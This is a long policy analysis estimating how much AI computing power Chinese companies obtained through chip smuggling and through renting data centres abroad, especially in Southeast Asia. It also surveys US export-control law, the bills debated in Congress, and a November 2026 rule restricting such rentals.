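Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a seller there. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total from both ends, running each calculation many times with different plausible inputs. For the supply end, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e, and calculated roughly:

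smuggled capacity = alleged capacity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the same set of allegations, a 10% rate gives a total eight times as large as an 80% rate. The published median of 530,000 implies that Epoch AI counted only about half of the alleged capacity as having arrived.

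For the Chinese end, the calculation was:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Their sales are much less certain, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves.

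| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the two methods is some reassurance, but their intervals are so wide that they were very likely to overlap. Two earlier estimates, by the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, also fall within the range, but they are not independent checks, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS and ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure.

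A bigger weakness is that the total depends heavily on two unproven cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e of the alleged chips and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone to China. If they were all in a Malaysian warehouse, the alleged total would fall to around 171,000. Those chips would then be available to rent, so adding estimates of smuggled and rented capacity together risks counting them twice.

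Shipments that have been traced individually add up to far less. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so these figures are a minimum.

### Chinese imports and Malaysian exports

Trade statistics offer another approach, because two governments record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because an exporter without a licence has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials. The importer has less to fear, since China does not ban the sale of chips that the United States restricts.

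But China attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country generally records the destination it knows about when the goods leave. If a factory in Malaysia sends computers to China through Hong Kong or Singapore, China can count them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia counts them as exports to Hong Kong or Singapore. This could explain much of the gap without any smuggling. The same convention can also hide smuggling, because a server assembled in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese, and so would not add to the gap.

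Customs categories are another problem. Megaspeed's first known shipment entered Malaysia under a code for miscellaneous computer units, which also covers equipment without AI chips. Officials in two countries may file the same machine under different codes or record it in different years. Freight and insurance, which China includes in its import values, usually add only a few per cent, far too little to explain a sixfold difference.

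If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. Prosecutors and journalists may have already described some of these servers, so adding the figure to Epoch AI's count of allegations could count them twice.

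## How much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad

Nobody keeps a public register of who rents AI chips, so every figure for the total that Chinese companies rent abroad is an estimate. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study from spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, but none would say.

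*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The lower figure is the sum of reported deals, while the higher one counts every chip a Chinese company could in theory have rented.

### From 20 million H100e to 9 million

King starts from Epoch AI's count of the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied between 2022 and the end of 2025, then subtracts those that were not for rent.

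| Step | Taken away, H100e | Left, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All chips supplied, 2022 to 2025 | – | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that sell no cloud services | 4 million | 16 million |
| Remove capacity set aside for leading US AI laboratories | 5 million | 11 million |
| Sort through the buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 2 million | 9 million |

Subtracting the first 4 million assumes that companies without a cloud business rent out no capacity. That assumption has become less reliable since SpaceX began renting capacity to Anthropic in 2026, but this matters here only if such companies also rent to Chinese companies.

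King's figure of 5 million for the laboratories includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need three to six months to test and commission new chips. This step assumes that no one else can use capacity set aside for a laboratory, but renters sublet what they don't need, and Anthropic was reportedly handing some chips back by late November.

The last step is the hardest to check. "Other" covers Nvidia's customers apart from the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. It presumably mixes small neoclouds with companies and governments that bought chips for their own use, and sales figures alone can't separate the two groups. But the small neoclouds matter a lot here. Zakaria calls Chinese access to neoclouds the least understood part of the subject, and had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking these companies for capacity.

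The figure of 9 million H100e would be correct only if Chinese companies had rented every available chip. King does not believe they did, and calls the figure outsized compared with what journalists have reported. The figure is also not a firm upper limit for late 2026, because it excludes all chips sold that year. Some of the chips it includes may have been smuggled into China.

### The 670,000 from reported deals

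King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000, if the reports are accurate. Washington reportedly caps H200 licences at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer, so nine customers would have to buy their full allowance to get as much capacity.

Most of the 670,000 must come from a few very large projects. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta and Tencent's Japanese deal, both public when King was writing, together provide about 40,000 H100e, or 6% of the total. A single 400-megawatt cluster of Blackwell chips would provide about 480,000.

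It therefore matters a lot whether the largest projects are finished. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount of capacity in Malaysia, so the total could include halls that have no chips yet. If it does, the amount in use could be less than King's lower bound.

### ChinaTalk's simulation

Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats one calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and got a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Epoch AI used the same method to estimate smuggling.

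In simplified form, the calculation is:

rented capacity = sum of capacity at known projects × allowance for undiscovered renting

Zakaria gave INF Tech's cluster a narrow range because its chip count is known. The ranges are wider for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, for which Zakaria relied on tenders and other reports. The estimate depends most on a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle.

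The allowance for undiscovered renting is largely a guess. If Zakaria had started from King's 670,000 H100e, a median of 1,026,000 would mean that journalists had found about two-thirds of the capacity. Epoch AI assumed that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. At that rate, King's figure would imply a total of 2.7 million. Two-thirds seems more reasonable for renting, because much of the capacity is at a few huge sites, which are hard to hide. But it could be far too high for the small leases that go through resellers.

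King describes the two estimates as similar, but both rely heavily on press reports about the same few projects, so they are not independent. If the Johor cluster turned out to be half the expected size, both estimates would be too high.

Zakaria also writes that latency probably prevents Chinese companies from using this capacity for large-scale training. That is probably wrong, because the delay is between China and the cluster, not between the chips. A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the article and added that limits on exporting Chinese users' data were probably a bigger obstacle.

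### China's total computing power, counted from chips

Judging the significance of a million rented H100e requires a figure for what China already has. Zakaria used mostly Epoch AI's data and company reports to add up the chips in China by origin, and included the rented capacity as a fourth source.

| Source | Median, H100e | Range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
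| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, so it is not really a 90% range, although ChinaTalk calls it one. The total would be as low as 1.8 million only if all four true figures were near the bottom of their ranges. If the errors were independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

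The smuggled and rented figures may also count some of the same chips, such as those missing from Megaspeed's sites.

Excluding rented capacity, Zakaria's total for China is about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a similar total of about 2 million. But the two totals agree partly because Zakaria used Epoch AI's data for legal purchases and Huawei's chips.

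According to an official Chinese speech, which another reader cited under the article, the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). This figure is a more independent check on Zakaria's 1.8 million H100s. It equals about 1.6 million H100s if the officials counted 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit operations.

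More recently, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Depending on how many are Blackwells, that is between 1.0 and 1.8 million H100e, or two to four times Zakaria's figure for smuggling. Part of the difference could be chips that arrived during 2026. If Nanos and colleagues are right, the total is much larger than ChinaTalk's figures suggest, and the same rented capacity is a smaller share of it.

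### China's total, counted from workloads

The next day ChinaTalk published a second article under the same title, in which Nick Corvino instead estimated how much AI work China does and how many chips that would take. Zakaria and Corvino compared results only after both had finished, and each had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino begins with inference. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and recommendation feeds would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy periods, Corvino assumes that installed chips are in use 55% of the time:

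237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

For training, Corvino starts with the 2.788 million GPU-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, adds half again for likely under-reporting, and multiplies up for several runs a year at five large companies, plus smaller laboratories and state bodies. The result is about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% use, each chip provides 2,336 hours:

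298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

The two parts come to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the fewest chips that could do the work. Many more chips must be in transit, newly installed, held in reserve or idle between runs. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Dividing by 20% in this last step multiplies the answer by five, and Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from figures others had proposed. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Almost any result Zakaria was likely to get would have fallen within that range.

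The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes chips idle at that moment, because Corvino allowed for quiet nights and gaps between training runs. The capacity in use is 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training, or 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

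The two totals also cover different sets of chips. Corvino describes the 2.8 million as China's stock of chips, while Zakaria's total includes more than a million that foreign companies own. Only the 1.8 million chips that Zakaria counts in China are comparable. That number is still compatible with a corrected demand figure of 1.4 million, because the demand figure is so uncertain. The near-match between the totals is therefore mostly a coincidence and adds hardly any support to the estimate of rented capacity.

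Tencent's 15,000 B200s from the Japanese provider would supply about 299 million H100e-hours in a year, as much as Corvino's article assumes for all training in China. King's 670,000 H100e could supply that amount in 19 days. Either Chinese developers train far more than Corvino assumed, or much of the rented capacity is used for other work or was not yet running.

All three are probably partly true. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, and developers have since moved to larger models and much more reinforcement learning. ByteDance, which accounts for some of the largest leases, serves hundreds of millions of TikTok users outside China. In the estimate for recommendation feeds, Corvino names only services for users in China, such as Douyin and Taobao, so the estimate would leave out most of the computing used to serve TikTok's users.

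### What share of China's capacity is rented

Zakaria's million rented H100e makes up 36% of the 2.8 million total and adds 56% to the 1.8 million in China. King says the same million adds 80% or more, and that 670,000 adds over 60%. Those percentages imply that King started from only about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e, which is roughly what China has bought legally or made itself, so King seems to have left out smuggled chips.

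The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate. According to Garcia Herrero, it expects rented capacity to make up 23% of China's total in 2026 and possibly 32% by 2027. To turn a share into a quantity, one needs the amount of capacity at home:

rented capacity = capacity in China × share ÷ (1 − share)

If Chinese companies have 1.8 million H100e in China and rent 23% of their total capacity abroad, they rent about 540,000 H100e. China's domestic stock grew during 2026, and with 3 million H100e there, the same share would mean about 900,000 rented abroad. The institute's percentage is therefore consistent with both King's lower bound and a figure close to ChinaTalk's median. The forecast for 2027 predates the US rule of November 2026, or at least doesn't account for how much the rule might reduce rented capacity.

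For inference, H100e figures overstate how much China depends on rented chips. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their processing speed is low. Yet Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference because of its high memory bandwidth. If each H20 counted as one H100, the rented share would fall from 36% to 25%.

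### The data centres in Southeast Asia

The New York Times found that 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are involved in some way in renting computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper used investment filings, trade records and industry research data.

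The 29 data centres were built by companies with partial Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers, so some may have no Chinese tenants. A company with some Chinese shareholders could rent a whole building to an American tenant, and a builder with one Chinese customer could have other sites where that customer rents nothing. The count also gives a small site the same weight as a campus ten times its size and does not separate AI chips from ordinary servers. However, the newspaper presents 29 as a minimum because many operators do not name their tenants.

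Garcia Herrero measured capacity instead of buildings, counting only known owners and tenants. By this measure, 32% of live data-centre capacity in the same four countries has links to China, compared with 34% of buildings in the Times count. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share of capacity is over 45%. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the four-country share would reach 63%. Bridge and DayOne hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Their main link to China is ByteDance, so ByteDance's plans have a large effect on any estimate for the region.

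According to the Times analysis, American banks, hedge funds and public pension administrators had invested $7.5 billion by the end of September 2026 in companies that have relationships with China and that build, supply or operate data centres in the region. For example, the American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish Bridge in 2017. Bridge opened a site in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022, and its backers include California's public employees' pension fund.

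The $7.5 billion would buy about 435,000 H100e at the price Indosat paid for INF Tech's racks. But much of the money went into companies that also construct buildings and serve other customers, so the sum doesn't measure how many chips were bought for Chinese tenants. It also doesn't show that Americans paid for most of the boom. Garcia Herrero reports $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several banks) for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, with the region's banks as the largest known lenders. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards one ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in the region.

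Nvidia's sales figures are an even less direct measure, because chips may be installed somewhere other than the billing address. Faisal notes that sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025 and reached nearly a quarter of the company's quarterly revenue.

### Testing the chip counts against electricity

The power supply of operating data centres limits how many chips Chinese companies can be using. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reports that the region has 6 gigawatts of planned capacity, four times what it has in operation. That implies about 1.5 gigawatts in operation in August 2026.

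Multiplying the 1.5 gigawatts by Garcia Herrero's percentages gives the power available to companies with links to China. The last two columns of the table assume that AI chips use all of this power and that each megawatt supports 690 H100e with H100s or 1,200 with GB200s.

| Assumption about tenants | Capacity linked to China | If all H100s | If all GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known owners and tenants only (32%) | 480 MW | 330,000 H100e | 580,000 H100e |
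| Every unknown tenant is Chinese (63%) | 945 MW | 650,000 H100e | 1.1 million H100e |

Garcia Herrero also reports that about two-thirds of Chinese demand for rented capacity abroad goes to Southeast Asia. That would put about 450,000 of King's 670,000 H100e in the region, and about 680,000 of ChinaTalk's million. King's 450,000 would fit within the 480 megawatts only if AI chips used most of that power and many of them were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's 680,000 would not fit even if every chip were a GB200, unless many of the unknown tenants were also Chinese.

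The 480 megawatts must also power ordinary servers and storage, which seem to use most of the data-centre electricity in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. The AI chips in China, equivalent to 1.8 million H100s, would need about 2.6 gigawatts if they were as efficient as H100s. They need somewhat more because many are less efficient. AI chips probably use a much larger share of the power in Johor's new halls, but there are no published figures.

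The 1.5-gigawatt figure may also be wrong. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and figures for Southeast Asia may be nearly as unreliable. Still, the test suggests that ChinaTalk's median includes a good deal of capacity that was not running in mid-2026.

Other evidence also suggests that some of the contracted capacity was not yet running. Johor alone had over 2.3 gigawatts under contract in August 2026, more than the whole region seems to have been running. Tan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that much of the computing power under construction in the region "will serve" Chinese customers who had already reserved it.

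The remaining third of the demand is even harder to trace. It includes the leases in Japan and Norway and could include capacity in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Times count and Garcia Herrero's percentages include none of this capacity.

### The range the evidence supports

A reasonable range for capacity under contract in mid-2026, including unfinished clusters, is about 700,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The lower end is King's total from reported deals, and the upper end is the top of ChinaTalk's range. The true figure could fall outside this range, because journalists may have missed large leases and customers may have cancelled others.

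The amount in use was probably smaller, between 300,000 and 1 million H100e. The lower end assumes that a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell chips used half of the 480 megawatts with known Chinese links, and that Southeast Asia accounted for two-thirds of the world total. The upper end is close to ChinaTalk's median, and would require either many unidentified Chinese tenants or much more capacity outside Southeast Asia than Garcia Herrero's two-thirds implies. If 1.8 million H100e were in China, rented chips would make up between 14% and 36% of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

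These ranges cover computing power of all kinds. None of the estimates separates chips used to train language models from chips used to recommend videos or answer customers' questions, and a large tenant can move the same chips from one job to another within a day. The largest uncertainty in Zakaria's simulation is how many chips ByteDance was running in the Oracle cluster in Johor, so that number would be the most useful one to learn.

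## What US law allowed before November 2026, and the dispute over changing it

Most of the rentals described so far were lawful because US export law covered the movement of goods, and renting a chip remotely does not move it. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, attributes this to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. Computing time is a service, so it fits none of these categories.

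### Why BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export

BIS took this view long before AI developers were competing for GPUs. In October 2008, a company asked whether selling computing capacity over the internet made it an exporter. BIS (2009) replied that the export regulations did not cover the service because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality and was not the exporter of any results that customers sent abroad.

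BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software, so a foreign government that runs restricted encryption software on a US server without downloading it has not received an export.

BIS could still restrict remote use indirectly, by attaching conditions to the machine's export. In 2009, one of its standing permissions for exporting computers already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers, in person or over a network. BIS decided not to apply this ban to cloud services that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. A dedicated lease like INF Tech's would not have had that problem, because a single tenant used 32 known racks.

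But a company without a Chinese parent could bring advanced chips to Malaysia or Indonesia without a licence, so BIS could not attach licence conditions to those shipments. Tan writes that where exporters did need a licence, BIS had not historically used such conditions to restrict remote access. BIS had even less control over data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

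### What could already get a supplier into trouble

Some rentals were unlawful even under the 2009 opinion. Americans needed a licence to provide any service that they knew would directly help develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability", so the requirement could apply even to a supplier who was not certain.

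Providers also faced risk from customers on the Entity List. The list restricts the supply of items, so iFlytek could rent time on A100s while listed. If the provider also sent such a customer non-public software or technical instructions, that was an export and could require a licence. Freshfields adds that Americans who support certain activities may need a separate licence from the Treasury, which runs US financial sanctions.

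US rules also forbid false statements to the government about an export, including statements that reach it through another company. A buyer that gives a server maker a false end-user name for the export papers breaks the law even if the chips never leave Malaysia. A tenant that hides its identity from its provider behind a shell company runs a similar risk if the provider passes the false name to the exporter.

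### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have required a licence for certain advanced chips worldwide and imposed the first US export controls on model weights. The licence requirement would have let BIS set conditions on the remote use of chips bound for Southeast Asia.

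The controls on weights could also have affected tenants, because a Chinese developer that trains abroad has to transfer the weights back to China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists among the changes a "foreign direct product" rule for weights, a type of rule that extends US controls to some things made abroad with US technology. But the controls applied only to certain closed models, and some leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, let anyone download their weights.

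On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS said it would not enforce the rule while it worked on a replacement.

The same day, BIS (2025) published a policy statement that updated its earlier opinions. It warned that three activities could require a licence if those involved knew that the resulting AI model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

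- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau
- transferring chips already in a data centre to someone who will use them for such training
- supporting such training as a US person.

BIS defined a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user. A new tenant could therefore count as a transfer even if the chips stayed in place. That reading went well beyond the 2009 opinion.

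Ordinary commercial training remained lawful, and the statement did not address inference. But a supplier could not easily tell whether a tenant's training was ordinary commercial work, since a language model that summarises business reports can also summarise intercepted messages. BIS warned suppliers not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out. It also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons programmes, even if they had broken no rule.

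Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads the statement as a warning aimed especially at foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the May documents were not regulations, though they raised the standard of care BIS expected. The statement may have discouraged some suppliers but did not stop the trade. Indosat had INF Tech's racks in place five months later, and Tencent's $1.2 billion deal became public in December.

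### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to deal with rentals directly through the Remote Access Security Act. A first version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The act would let BIS control remote access, but it would not itself ban any rental. BIS would have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and uses were covered. Baker McKenzie explains that the House text covers access only if the commerce secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. Freshfields notes that the bill would reach providers that were merely negligent about who was using their machines.

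Republican Senator Dave McCormick and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden sponsored a narrower companion bill, S. 3519. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers it too narrow. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* bases its argument on the US standards agency's three categories of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and supplies tools, and the customer brings its own code and data. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot, over the internet.

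| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the user reaches | Any item subject to the export regulations | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| How | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Who | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |

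IAPS objects that a company barred by the Senate bill from renting bare machines could still train the same model on a managed platform. It recommends extending the bill to platforms, including any managed service on which customers can develop, train, fine-tune or run AI models. IAPS would leave the Senate's narrower list of items unchanged so that the bill does not cover too much ordinary software.

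The argument is convincing because the two products are so similar. INF Tech's lease and others like it are probably infrastructure, so the Senate text would have covered them. But a provider could install management software on the same racks, have the tenant submit its training jobs through that software, and call the result a platform. The Senate's definition of the user may leave another gap, because it covers companies located or headquartered in the listed countries. A Singapore subsidiary such as ByteDance's Spring might argue that it is neither.

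Adding finished software would have much wider effects, because it would give BIS clear authority over who may use American AI models as well as who may rent chips. The government has already tried to control access to models using other powers. In 2026 the commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, and the company shut off access. IAPS found it unclear whether existing law allowed that requirement to cover remote use. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the act to limit such controls, instead of leaving the executive branch to rely on poorly suited powers.

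Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass the act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, but the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar had introduced a milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Resellers that profit from not questioning their customers would have little reason to report them.

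### The August 2026 review and the defence bill

The administration's position was inconsistent. BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing Chinese access to chips abroad a few days after Kratsios accused Moonshot in July. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they were compiling two lists of countries. One covered countries with black markets that moved chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. The other covered countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, although that was generally legal.

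By then the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Stanciuc adds that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts without new legislation. In November BIS acted indirectly, by requiring licences for chips sent to data centres that serve large Chinese tenants.

Congress was by then working on a firmer legal basis through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version. It would ban exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), before licensing exports of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that they would not "facilitate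 remote access by unauthorized parties".

The chip measures still needed the support of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which also handles the Remote Access Security Act. Scott first endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the package also included McCormick-backed language on overseas data centres.

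A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Former National Security Council official Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would go further than the Remote Access Security Act, which lets BIS decide whether to require them. McGuire had campaigned for the act. It is unclear from his summary which cloud services the bill would cover. The House had not yet voted on the bill but could do so that week.

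### The case for restricting rentals

The main argument for extending the law to remote use, made by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in a letter to Senate leaders, is that a company no longer needs to possess chips to benefit from them. Tencent, for example, is not allowed to buy Blackwell chips but got the use of 15,000 through a Japanese provider, which the letter identifies as Datasection. McGuire also signed the letter, as did Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network.

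Supporters of restrictions are right that a rented chip does the same arithmetic as a purchased one. Opponents mostly dispute whether restrictions would do more good than harm.

The signatories also argue that Chinese civilian AI reaches the military. They cite a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. This makes it plausible that some tenants of foreign data centres also supply the military, but the signatories do not identify a rented cluster that trained a military system. They also cite a US official's warning that DeepSeek supports Chinese military and intelligence operations. However, DeepSeek reportedly trains in China on chips it already had, and restricting rentals would do little to constrain a company in that position.

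Tan also describes a commercial argument. American developers have spent billions of dollars on their models, and Chinese competitors could catch up sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, by renting American computing power.

### Lost sales, retaliation and Chinese chips

Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. Supporters of restrictions reply that this access gives Chinese competitors time to catch up. Both could be true, since a developer can depend on Nvidia's software and still take customers from OpenAI.

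The sales at stake are large, but Nvidia might keep many of them. At the price Indosat paid for INF Tech's racks, the 670,000 H100e in King's count of reported deals would cost about $11.5 billion. That sum covers several years and includes the server makers' share. By comparison, Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from selling less advanced chips in China. During a shortage like the one in early 2026, other customers would probably buy most of the chips. If the excess supply reported in late November lasts, Nvidia would lose more of those sales for good.

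Opponents also fear retaliation. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China restricted rare earth exports in response to this and to US tariffs. The two governments then suspended the extended controls and the rare earth restrictions for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and the US defence industry needs them. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

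The two sides also disagree about bargaining power. Supporters think cutting off rentals would make licences to buy American chips more valuable to Beijing, because Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives. Tan presents the opposing view, that Washington can use this threat only once and should save it until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Passing the Remote Access Security Act without immediately using it would be a compromise, since the authority alone could serve as a threat. The defence bill, as McGuire describes it, would rule out that compromise.

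Another objection is that restrictions would push customers towards Chinese chips. Beijing might speed up its efforts to replace American technology, and data-centre owners in Southeast Asia might choose Chinese suppliers to avoid American paperwork. But Beijing was already steering companies towards domestic chips before the United States restricted rentals, and Tan acknowledges that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. The risk will grow if Chinese factories overcome that shortage.

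### The cost to host countries

The rules would burden Southeast Asian governments, which did not choose them. Data centres in the region would have to investigate customers for the US government and turn some away. Tan expects diplomatic objections, because the rules would extend US authority over data centres in other countries. The rules would also make it harder for the region to stay neutral between the United States and China, and would put local banks' loans to data centres at risk.

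Supporters can reply that host countries have no right to American chips and have always received them subject to US law. That answers the legal objection, but BIS still needs these governments' help to inspect data centres and catch smugglers, and a government that has just lost investment may be less willing to give it. Restricting only foreign data centres might also send tenants to American ones, so Tan thinks it makes sense to cover both at once.

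### Watching and switching off rented chips

The argument most specific to renting is that the United States can keep some control over a rented chip, but not over one sold to a Chinese company. A cloud company can monitor a customer's use and cancel the account. Tan points out that US surveillance law lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. If Chinese developers moved to their own chips at home, American agencies could lose that source.

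This benefit depends on who owns the cluster. It is most plausible for ByteDance's Johor cluster with Oracle, an American company. Indosat, Nscale and Datasection are foreign companies, so an American agency would have a weaker legal claim on their records. The developers with the most to hide can choose a provider whose records American agencies can't easily obtain. Tan leaves open how valuable the intelligence is.

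Switching off a cluster would prevent further training on it, but a tenant that had already copied a finished model's weights to China could keep running the model on chips there indefinitely. Washington would therefore have to discover a training run and cut it off before it finished, and a run may last only a few months.

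## The US rule of November 2026 and its first effects

On 16 November 2026, a few months after the Commerce Department shelved its earlier drafts, BIS released a rule restricting the rental of AI chips to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means companies must comply at once and can comment afterwards, in this case for 60 days. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to issue the 132-page rule without prior notice.

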